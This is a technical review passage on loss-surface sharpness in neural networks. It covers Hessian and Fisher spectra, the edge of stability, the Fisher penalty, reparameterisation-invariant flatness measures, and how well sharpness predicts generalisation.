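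*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports Hessian spectra for a VGG-11 with 28 million weights on several image data sets. Most eigenvalues lie close to zero, but a few, about as many as there are classes, are large and separate from the rest. Some eigenvalues are negative, so the loss curves downwards in those directions. The large eigenvalues all come from the part of the Hessian that equals the Fisher matrix for cross-entropy loss. Most of the spread near zero comes from the other part, which depends on the prediction errors.

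Most of the zero eigenvalues follow from a count like Cooper's, except that each training example can contribute at most one direction per class to the Fisher matrix. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, at most 500,000 of the 28 million eigenvalues can be nonzero, so more than 98% are exactly zero. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) uses the same fact to compute the Fisher spectrum of a CIFAR-10 network from a much smaller matrix, with one row for each pair of example and class. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) shows that the rank of a feedforward network's Hessian is at most a constant times the number of neurons times the number of classes.

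The large eigenvalues probably match the classes because examples of the same class have similar gradients, which add up along a shared direction. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) tested this on small networks trained to separate 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points, and the number of large eigenvalues always equalled the number of clusters. Later work found a second group of eigenvalues, smaller than these but larger than the bulk. According to *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024), K classes produce K large eigenvalues and K(K − 1) intermediate ones, so ten classes produce 10 large and 90 intermediate eigenvalues.

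Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, found that in wide networks with random weights, the largest Fisher eigenvalue is already huge and almost all the others are near zero, so a lopsided spectrum does not show that a network has learned anything. There are still competing explanations for the full pattern. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces it to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many identical eigenvalues, which split into clusters when the symmetry breaks.

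With a spectrum like this, λmax describes a single direction, and the trace depends mainly on the few large eigenvalues. An effective rank instead counts the directions whose curvature is well above some level c:

effective rank = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c).

An eigenvalue far above c adds almost 1 to the count, and one far below c adds almost nothing. The table compares two made-up networks, with c = 0.001.

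| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Large eigenvalues | 10 of size 10 | 10 of size 20 |
| Small eigenvalues | 1,000 of size 0.01 | 100 of size 0.01 |
| λmax | 10 | 20 |
| Trace | 110 | 201 |
| Effective rank | 919 | 101 |

Network A is flatter by λmax and by the trace, and network B is flatter by effective rank.

### The edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent can settle only where λmax is at most 2/η, and the final values Wu, Ma and E measured were just below this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found out why in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by tracking λmax throughout training. Below the limit, λmax tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reaches 2/η, it stays at or just above that value, while the training loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run.

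One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01. When λmax reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last. About 215 steps later the training loss spiked. Training then recovered and the loss continued to fall, whereas a purely quadratic loss would have kept growing. In another run, they cut the learning rate by a third after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The curvature immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit.

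In a VGG network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to follow the path of steepest descent almost exactly. Keeping λmax below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps. A small learning rate therefore lets training enter regions of high curvature that a large learning rate prevents it from entering.

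That rule fails at the lowest learning rates if the number of steps is fixed. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. At the smallest rates, the loss hardly changed and λmax ended below its initial value. At intermediate rates, λmax rose with the learning rate, because training got further along the path on which curvature grows. It fell in proportion to 1/η only at high rates. Below those rates, the ten optimisers gave almost the same curves once Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rate for momentum.

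Cohen and colleagues did not claim that λmax affects generalisation. They found that, under cross-entropy loss, λmax usually drops at the end of training as the network becomes confident, so measuring it then can miss how sharp the earlier regions were.

### The early Fisher trace

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2021), Jastrzębski and colleagues asked whether curvature in the first few epochs predicts final test accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each run, they recorded the trace of the Fisher matrix when the training loss first fell below a set threshold. The loss crossed that threshold between the second and seventh epochs, roughly when the trace peaked.

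Runs with a higher trace early in training ended with lower test accuracy. This held across learning rates on all three data sets and across batch sizes on the two CIFAR sets. Most runs fitted at least about 99% of their training examples, so poor optimisation does not explain the differences. But each comparison covers only three learning rates or three batch sizes, so anything else that changes steadily with the learning rate or batch size would correlate with test accuracy just as well.

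### The Fisher penalty

To go beyond correlation, Jastrzębski and colleagues lowered the trace directly. Their Fisher penalty adds a term to the loss on each batch:

(1/B) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + α · |(1/B) Σᵢ g(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)|².

Here yᵢ is the true label, ŷᵢ is a label drawn from the model's predictions, g is the gradient of the loss for a given input and label, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The trace is the average squared length of the gradients for sampled labels, while the penalty uses the squared length of their average, which takes less computation. For any input, these gradients average to zero over labels drawn from the model, so the cross terms between examples cancel on average and the expected value of the penalised quantity is tr(F)/B. To save more time, they recomputed the penalty's gradient only every ten steps.

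They first used learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one. This lowered test accuracy by up to 9 points, although the networks still fitted almost all their training data. For SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.94% at the best learning rate and 71.32% at a tenth of it. Adding the Fisher penalty at the low rate raised accuracy to 79.66%. The trace of the Fisher information matrix peaked at 24.2 at the best rate, 52.1 at the low rate and 19.6 at the low rate with the penalty.

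The penalty also helped with large batches. With a batch ten times larger and half the usual learning rate, it raised SimpleCNN's accuracy from 73.59% to 78.7%.

A second set of experiments tested the penalty at the best learning rate, with the usual random flips and crops of the images.

| Network and data | Best learning rate | With Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.70% | 60.00% |
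| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 65.08% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 71.53% |
| SimpleCNN, CIFAR-10 | 87.16% | 87.52% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.41% | 74.19% |

TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small images taken from ImageNet. The gain of 5.3 points on this data set is the largest in the table but also the least certain, because Jastrzębski and colleagues held out no validation images for it and it is unclear what they used to choose α.

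Final accuracy depended heavily on when the penalty was switched on. It was introduced after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 epochs, still at the low learning rate. A short delay seemed to help slightly, but later starts gave much lower final accuracy, which never reached that of training at the best learning rate.

Another experiment suggests that the early phase of training has a lasting effect. One network trained for 20 epochs with strong regularisation and another with weak regularisation. Each was then continued eight times with weak regularisation and different random seeds. The runs that had started with a low Fisher trace ended at minima with a lower Hessian trace, even though the later training was the same.

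### Mislabelled examples

Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the penalty on gradient size helps by slowing memorisation. A small gradient step on one example lowers its loss by about η|g|², so examples with larger gradients are learned faster. Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples first. The mislabelled examples then have larger gradients, so the penalty should slow the learning of them more.

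To test this, they gave random labels to a quarter or half of the CIFAR-100 training images. With a quarter of the images randomly labelled and no penalty, VGG-11 eventually fitted 99.56% of the mislabelled images. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation result. Mixup, included for comparison, trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

| Network | Random labels | No penalty | Mixup | Fisher penalty |
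|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 25% | 41.74% | 52.31% | 60.18% |
| VGG-11 | 50% | 30.05% | 39.15% | 51.33% |
| ResNet-52 | 25% | 53.30% | 61.61% | 58.31% |
| ResNet-52 | 50% | 43.35% | 51.71% | 47.99% |

The penalty also slowed learning on correctly labelled images. VGG-11 fitted 79.52% of them by the end of training, compared with 99.79% without the penalty. But at any given accuracy on the correctly labelled images, the penalised network had memorised fewer of the mislabelled ones.

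In the earlier comparison, SimpleCNN fitted only 93.80% of its ordinary training images with the penalty at the low learning rate, against 100% without it. Part of its gain in test accuracy may therefore come from leaving some examples unlearned, rather than from finding a flatter solution among those that fit equally well. This explanation is less likely for the wide ResNet in the second set of experiments, which fitted 99.97% of the CIFAR-100 training images with or without the penalty and still gained two points of test accuracy with it.

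### Curvature or gradient size?

The Fisher penalty is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the correlation. It shows that penalising these gradients early in training can improve generalisation. It is harder to tell whether the penalty works by lowering curvature, and the alternatives that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested make that doubtful.

One alternative penalises gradients computed with uniformly random labels, and another uses the true labels. The table gives test accuracy, with the peak Fisher trace in brackets. All penalised runs used the low learning rate.

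| Network and data | Best rate, no penalty | Fisher penalty | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% (24.2) | 79.66% (19.6) | 79.76% (25.4) | 75.73% (25.0) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% (24.7) | 66.41% (66.2) | 66.39% (73.7) | 64.42% (64.3) |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% (50.9) | 49.87% (64.9) | 48.26% (63.0) | 47.35% (58.5) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% (26.2) | 57.05% (56.5) | 58.15% (39.3) | 57.68% (40.9) |

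Random labels worked about as well as labels drawn from the model. This makes sense early in training, when the model's predictions are close to random. In the earlier one-weight classifier, the average squared gradient is 0.25 for both kinds of label when the predicted probability is 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.09 for labels drawn from the model and 0.41 for random ones, so the random-label penalty no longer tracks the Fisher trace.

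The peak trace also predicts accuracy poorly within the table. In SimpleCNN, the random-label and true-label penalties reached almost the same peak, but their test accuracies differed by four points. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher penalty matched or beat the best learning rate in all three networks, although its peak trace was higher each time, and more than twice as high in two of them. These runs should have done worse if the peak trace determined generalisation.

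Gradient size and its effect on which examples the network learns first explain these results at least as well as curvature does. Gradient size and curvature are hard to separate because any penalty that makes the network's outputs less sensitive to its weights lowers both. An experiment to decide between them would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

Large learning rates may also help by changing what the network learns. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates and then continued at a small one. The best test accuracy came only from initial rates in a narrow range just above the highest rate at which training converges. Rates below this range led to worse minima, though a larger rate could move the network out of them. Rates above it also gave worse results. In a synthetic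 task with known features, networks trained at rates in the best range relied on a few of the most relevant features, while those trained at lower rates spread their learning across all the features at once.

### The Takeuchi information criterion

An older statistical formula combines gradient variance and curvature. In the earlier calculation for a single direction with curvature h and gradient variance v, fitting N examples raises the average test loss by v/(2Nh) above its minimum. It also lowers the training loss by the same amount, because the weights have adapted to that particular sample. The gap between the two is therefore v/(Nh). Adding this up over all directions gives the Takeuchi information criterion, published in 1976:

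generalisation gap ≈ (1/N) · tr(C H⁻¹),

where C is the "empirical Fisher", which at a minimum is the covariance of the per-example gradients.

At a fixed gradient variance, a sharper minimum has a smaller gap, because each direction's contribution is divided by its curvature. With N = 10,000 examples and gradient variance v = 1, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.0001 to the gap and one with curvature 4 adds 0.000025. If the model's probabilities match the data, every direction adds 1/N, and the gap is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, as in the Akaike information criterion.

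Thomas and colleagues tested the Takeuchi formula on five small architectures and three image data sets. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the matrices exactly. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, which would make its inverse extremely large, so they dropped those below a set fraction of the largest. The formula predicted the generalisation gap very well, and much better than the trace of the Hessian did. But they computed both matrices on test data, and anyone with test data can measure the gap directly. The result therefore supports the formula more as an explanation of the gap than as a way to predict it.

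They also found that C and the Fisher matrix F pointed in nearly the same directions but differed in scale, and proposed the ratio tr(C)/tr(F) as a substitute that takes less computation. The ratio worked best when the gap was large, and it overestimated small gaps.

### Soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that this shortcut leaves out a factor. If C is α times F and F approximates H, then tr(CH⁻¹) is α times the number of directions with nonzero curvature. With weight decay, which adds ½c|w|² to the loss, that number becomes

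soft rank = tr[H(H + cI)⁻¹] = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c).

This is the same effective rank as before, with c now set by the weight decay used in training. A direction with curvature far below c adds little to the rank, because weight decay keeps the data from having much effect on the weights in that direction.

They prove that, for large N and weak weight decay, the gap is approximately the soft rank divided by N if the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. A calibrated network is correct on, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the gap would be about 0.092 for network A in the earlier table and 0.010 for network B, although B has the higher λmax and trace.

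Soft rank also fits the effects of weight decay better than the trace or λmax does. Granziol showed that weight decay can improve generalisation while raising both the trace and λmax. They rise because smaller weights make a classifier less confident and the cross-entropy loss more curved. Stronger weight decay also raises c, which lowers the soft rank.

Shoham and colleagues compared several measures on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They computed every measure from training data alone, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure ranks all the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

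| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Bayesian evidence penalty, ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/c) | 0.82 |
| Soft rank from a block-by-block approximation | 0.78 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| λmax | 0.08 |

A τ of 0.84 means about 92% of pairs of networks are in the right order, compared with 64% for the trace and 54% for λmax.

The comparison may favour the soft rank because the networks differed in weight decay, which enters the soft rank and the evidence penalty directly but not the trace or λmax. Some of the soft rank's advantage may therefore come from including c. Whether the low-compute approximation would work for large models is also uncertain. Granziol and Juarev found that block-by-block approximations of the Hessian can have errors as large as the Hessian itself, even in mid-sized language models.

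A more basic problem is the factor α, the ratio of a network's squared errors to its uncertainty. Shoham and colleagues show that α is at most 0.02 on the training data if the network gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.99. On new data, confident mistakes can make it very large. We therefore cannot estimate α from the training data once a network has fitted them almost perfectly. The soft rank also became a less reliable guide as overfitting increased.

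## Sharpness changes when the same network is rewritten

The trace, λmax and the box measure of Keskar and colleagues all describe the loss around one setting of the weights. But many settings can give the same function with very different sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) made this the best-known objection to the claim that flat minima generalise.

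### Rescaling two layers

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

The smallest example is the network f(x) = uvx, trained on the single data point x = 1, y = 1 with the loss ½(uv − 1)². It has no ReLU, but adding one would make no difference for positive weights and inputs. The perfect fits lie on the curve uv = 1, and all of them predict f(x) = x. The Hessian at these points is

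H = [[v², 1], [1, u²]].

Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction along the curve. The other equals the trace, u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks make identical predictions.

In a larger network, this rescaling divides the second derivatives for the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies those for the next layer's weights by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose λmax is as large as one likes. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. For example, if the Hessian has 500 non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 100 weights, rescaling can push at least 400 of the eigenvalues above any chosen value.

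Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region fails in a different way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. With a tolerance of 0.005, the region in the example is the strip where uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The strip is 0.2/u wide at a given u, so its area from u = 1 to u = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in u adds the same area, so the total is infinite.

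Keskar and colleagues' box partly adjusts for the size of the weights, since each weight can move by up to 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). Their measure is about 0.0008 at (1, 1) but about 50 at (1000, 0.001), because the "+ 1" makes the box wide enough for the second weight to double. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the version that searches random slices of weight space.

### What the objection rules out

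Two networks that compute the same function have the same test error, so a measure that differs between them cannot determine test error by itself. Sharpness could still correlate with test error among the networks that training produces, because training does not select arbitrarily among sets of weights that compute the same function.

In the example, let r = uv − 1 be the prediction error. A gradient step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru, which multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². When the steps are very small, u² − v² hardly changes during training. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) then ends at (1, 1), with a curvature of 2. A run that starts at (3, 0) keeps u² − v² at 9 and ends with a curvature of √(9² + 4) ≈ 9.2. Ordinary training can therefore produce the same function with different sharpness, here only because the starting weights differ.

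Larger steps remove some of this difference. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 4, so it cannot settle at the minimum (2, 0.5), where the curvature is 4.25. A run that starts near this point swings across the valley, and each swing brings u² and v² closer together. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) describes the same behaviour in networks with one unit per layer: gradient descent leaves a sharp minimum and moves along the valley until it reaches a flat enough point. Each valley in these networks has a single flattest point.

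Flat minima can also be identified without second derivatives. For the related loss (uv − 1)⁴, the Hessian is zero at every minimum, so the trace and λmax do not distinguish between them. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) instead compares the largest change in loss within small balls around each minimum, and finds that only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are flat.

The objection also does not show that flat minima generalise badly. If two adjacent layers contribute a and b to the trace, rescaling changes their total to a/α² + bα², which is never less than 2√(ab). When a and b are both positive, rescaling can therefore make a network arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. Comparing networks at their flattest rescaling would answer this part of the objection, but it would not settle whether flatness helps. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*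 (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that the flattest two-layer ReLU networks provably generalise in some settings and can fail to in others.

Dinh and colleagues argue more broadly that a change of variables can change sharpness. Take a single weight w with loss ½(w − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. Writing w as s³ and training s instead gives the same set of functions, but the curvature at the minimum is now 9. Some common techniques also change variables. Weight normalisation, for example, replaces a weight vector with a separate length and a vector v that supplies only the direction. The length of v has no effect on the function, so increasing it can make the loss arbitrarily flat with respect to v.

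They conclude that flatness means little unless one specifies the parameterisation. Sensitivity to inputs, which Ma and Ying used to connect flatness with generalisation, similarly depends on how the inputs are scaled. For example, measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every input gradient by 255.

### Adaptive sharpness

The obvious repair to Keskar and colleagues' box is to drop the "+ 1" and let each weight move only in proportion to its size. Kwon and others proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive sharpness. Its worst-case form is

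S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give a short proof that adaptive sharpness stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. Suppose that multiplying each weight wᵢ by a factor cᵢ leaves the function unchanged, whatever the weights are. If each shift of the rescaled weights is written as δᵢ = cᵢδ′ᵢ, the limit |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|cᵢwᵢ| becomes |δ′ᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|, which is the limit for the original weights. The shifted weights are cᵢ(wᵢ + δ′ᵢ), a rescaled version of w + δ′, so their loss is L(w + δ′). The search therefore covers the same losses before and after rescaling, and the maximum is the same.

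There is also an average-case form, in which each weight receives random noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. For small ρ, the average rise in loss is

½ρ² Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

Rescaling multiplies wᵢ² by cᵢ² and divides Hᵢᵢ by cᵢ², so each term wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ stays the same. In the uv example, the sum is u²v² + v²u² = 2 at every perfect fit.

This removes every symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants, whether it acts on whole layers or single neurons. Andriushchenko and colleagues check that it covers the main cases in residual networks and vision transformers. In a residual network, for example, batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it.

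With GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many transformers use, this rescaling only approximately preserves the function. Doubling the input of a GELU and halving its output changes its value at 1 from 0.84 to 0.98.

Adaptive sharpness can still change under symmetries that mix weights together. The attention scores in a transformer depend on the matrix product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Adaptive sharpness never perturbs a weight of zero, but if A is a rotation, it can turn that weight into a large one, which adaptive sharpness perturbs a great deal.

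### The Fisher–Rao norm

Tengyuan Liang and others proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in 2019. Its square is

wᵀFw = E[(g · w)²],

where F is the Fisher matrix and g is the gradient for a label drawn from the model. Rescaling a weight by c divides its entry in the gradient by c, so g · w does not change. The same cancellation works for the attention matrices, because any linear change of the weights that preserves the function changes the gradient in the opposite way.

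In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, the norm depends only on the network's outputs and its depth. Multiplying every weight by t multiplies the output f by tᴸ. Differentiating this at t = 1 gives w · ∇f = Lf. For squared error, F is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, so

wᵀFw = L² · average(f²).

In the uv example, this is 4 at every perfect fit. But the formula also shows a drawback of this complete invariance. At a perfect fit, the outputs on the training inputs equal the labels, so every perfect fit has the same Fisher–Rao norm on the training data, whether or not it generalises.

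With cross-entropy, the norm can differ between networks that fit the data equally well. It uses the average variance of the class scores under the predicted probabilities instead of the average of f², and this variance depends on how confident the network is.

### Relative flatness

Another repair multiplies the curvature of a layer by the squared size of its weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, defined the measures

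|w_l|² · λmax(H_l) and |w_l|² · tr(H_l),

where H_l is the Hessian for the weights w_l of layer l alone. Rescaling the layer by α multiplies |w_l|² by α² and divides H_l by α². When Petzka and colleagues rescaled the layers of trained image networks by random factors between 5 and 25, their measures stayed the same, while the unadjusted curvatures lost most of their correlation with the generalisation gap.

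These measures still change when the rescaling affects only one neuron. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (½, ½), so that f(x) = x for positive inputs. With squared error and x = 1, the trace version for the incoming weights is (1 + 1) × (¼ + ¼) = 1. Multiplying the first incoming weight by 10 and dividing the first outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function the same, but the measure rises to (100 + 1) × (0.0025 + 0.25) ≈ 25.5. Petzka and colleagues instead computed wᵀHw separately for each neuron's incoming weights and added up the results, which gives ½ in both cases. This sum has the same form as the Fisher–Rao norm, with the Hessian in place of the Fisher matrix.

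Later work used the name relative flatness for a version that also includes the curvature between different neurons. For the last layer of a classifier, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives it as

|h|² · tr(WᵀPW),

where h is the input to the layer, W has one row of weights per class, and P = diag(p) − ppᵀ is computed from the predicted probabilities p. It is unaffected by another symmetry, in which the same vector is added to every row of W. This adds the same number to every class score, and the softmax formula that turns scores into probabilities ignores it. The measure ignores it too, because each row of P sums to zero.

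Researchers have often used an upper bound, |W|² · |h|² · (1 − |p|²), instead of the exact measure, and this bound does change when the network is rewritten. With two classes and h = 1, the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (10.5, 9.5) give the same probabilities. The exact measure is 0.197 for both, but the bound is 0.197 for the first and about 79 for the second. Subtracting the average row of W from every row before computing the bound removes the problem.

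This matters for experiments that penalise the bound to test whether flatness causes generalisation. In 45 paired tests, Opazo took one training step from equivalent versions of the same network. Penalising the original bound pushed their predictions apart, while penalising the centred version kept them aligned.

The table shows how each measure responds to three changes that leave the predictions the same.

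| Measure | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single neurons | Adding a vector to every classifier row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and λmax | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Adaptive sharpness | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| Fisher–Rao norm | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |

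### One point for all equivalent networks

Miyagawa's measure treats all equivalent versions of a network as a single point, so it doesn't change when the network is rewritten as an equivalent one. These points form a quotient space, and the measure, called quotient flatness, is the trace of the Hessian in that space. When the network fits the data perfectly under squared error, quotient flatness equals the average squared length of the output gradients, also measured in the quotient space.

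In the uv example with positive weights, the loss is ½(s − 1)², where s = uv, so the curvature in s is 1 however u and v divide the product. But the curvature also depends on using s to measure distance. If the label were 3 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum would still be 1 when measured in s, but 9 when measured in ln s. Comparisons between different functions therefore depend on how distance is measured, and the symmetries alone do not determine that choice.

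Quotient flatness removes only the symmetries we choose to divide out. Swapping hidden neurons is harder to handle because a network with two identical neurons does not change when they swap places, and Miyagawa's theory excludes such networks. Swaps do not affect the trace or λmax, which don't depend on the order of the weights. The theory also requires squared error and a perfect fit, and the experiments testing its bounds use only 25 training examples.

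Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher matrix F to measure distance, and define sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H). If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old, then at a minimum F becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀFJ⁻¹ and H becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹. F⁻¹H therefore becomes J(F⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace, so sharpness at a minimum stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights.

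However, F usually has no inverse because, as Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out, any direction that leaves the function unchanged has zero Fisher information. In the uv example, F equals H and has a determinant of zero. One could leave out the zero directions, but F and H are equal at every perfect fit with squared error, so the measure would then equal the number of remaining directions, which is 1 everywhere along the curve in the uv example.

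In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the diagonals of the two matrices and adding a small constant to F, so their measure is no longer exactly invariant. When they varied the batch size on MNIST, the measure was always between 485 and 499 times the ordinary trace, so it added almost no information to the trace. They also present a generalisation bound as evidence that flatter minima generalise better, but sharpness is in the denominator, so the bound gets tighter as sharpness rises.

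### The scale of the outputs

Adaptive sharpness, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness do not remove the effect of confidence that Qiao and Wang described under cross-entropy. Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number changes the predicted probabilities, so it is not a reparameterisation. But it leaves the most probable class unchanged, so it does not affect test error.

For the one-weight classifier with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), adaptive sharpness (apart from the factor ½ρ²), the squared Fisher–Rao norm and Petzka and colleagues' measure all equal w²p(1 − p). This falls from 0.197 at w = 1 to 0.0045 at w = 10, so the classifier becomes about 43 times flatter by all three measures without changing any of its decisions. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so differences in sharpness between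 networks may partly reflect how long each was trained.

One remedy is to divide each example's class scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Tsuzuku and others proposed this normalisation in 2020, and Andriushchenko and colleagues measure sharpness both with and without it. Normalising removes the effect of the output scale, but it also discards real differences in confidence, which affect the test loss.

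Output scale matters for training methods too. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that on language tasks, sharpness-aware minimisation mostly regularised the statistics of the output scores instead of improving the geometry of the function (*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*).

### Is flatness only a stand-in?

A more radical response is to measure a property of the function instead of flatness in weight space. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021) proposes using the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the learned function. This probability includes all the weight settings that produce the function, so it stays the same when the network is rewritten from one of those settings to another. On image classification, it predicted generalisation more reliably than flatness did.

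*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) argues that sharpness cannot cause anything, because rewriting a network can increase its Hessian a hundredfold without changing a prediction. Bennett instead proposes "weakness", the volume of possible completions compatible with the learned function in the learner's own language. Roughly, a weaker function rules out less. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest function is the best worst-case strategy if future demands are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. He also argues that PAC-Bayes bounds work because they correlate with weakness.

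Rewriting a network can change its raw sharpness without changing the function it computes, so raw sharpness cannot directly cause a fixed function's test error. But sharpness can still influence which function training reaches, because gradient descent cannot settle where λmax exceeds 2/η. The argument from rewriting does not apply to measures that stay the same when the network is rewritten. Weakness depends on a choice of representation too, namely the language used to describe the possible completions.

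Bennett's main experiment compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training on MNIST. Generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness, so sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. With 100 networks, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the experiment does not settle whether weakness is the stronger predictor. Weakness also leaves about 86% of the variance in generalisation unexplained. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, its correlation with generalisation was similar, at 0.384.

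Bennett also reports that the difference in generalisation between batch sizes on MNIST shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. (Bennett describes this difference as an advantage for large batches, the reverse of what Keskar and colleagues found.) Bennett concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. But a real cause can matter less as data accumulate. Weight decay, for example, changes the fitted function directly, yet it usually helps less when there are enough examples to determine the function without it. Most networks also make few errors on MNIST when trained on all 60,000 images, which leaves little room for any difference. A correlation across 100 trained networks cannot show that weakness is the cause of better generalisation. That would take an experiment that changes weakness while holding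 other properties of the network fixed.

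## How well sharpness predicts test error

A network's weights can be changed in ways that alter its sharpness but not its outputs, so its test error stays the same. The claim that flat minima generalise can therefore only be about the networks that training produces. Researchers test it by training many networks with different settings, ranking them by sharpness and by test error, and checking how well the two rankings agree.

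### Comparing two rankings

The usual score is Kendall's τ. For M networks with test errors tᵢ and sharpness values sᵢ,

τ = [2 / (M(M − 1))] · Σ sign(tᵢ − tⱼ) · sign(sᵢ − sⱼ), with the sum over all pairs of networks.

The score is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower test error.

A single τ for a mixed collection of networks can mislead. Take nine made-up networks, three for each of three levels of data augmentation:

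| Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 30%, 31%, 32% |
| Weak | 4, 5, 6 | 20%, 21%, 22% |
| Strong | 7, 8, 9 | 10%, 11%, 12% |

Within each row, the sharper network always does worse, so τ is 1. The nine networks form 36 pairs. Sharpness ranks the 9 pairs within rows correctly and the 27 pairs between rows incorrectly, so the pooled τ is (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5. If the sharpness values ran in the opposite order, from 9 down to 1, τ would be −1 within each row and 0.5 when pooled. Sharpness would then look like a useful predictor even though it misranked every pair of networks trained with the same augmentation.

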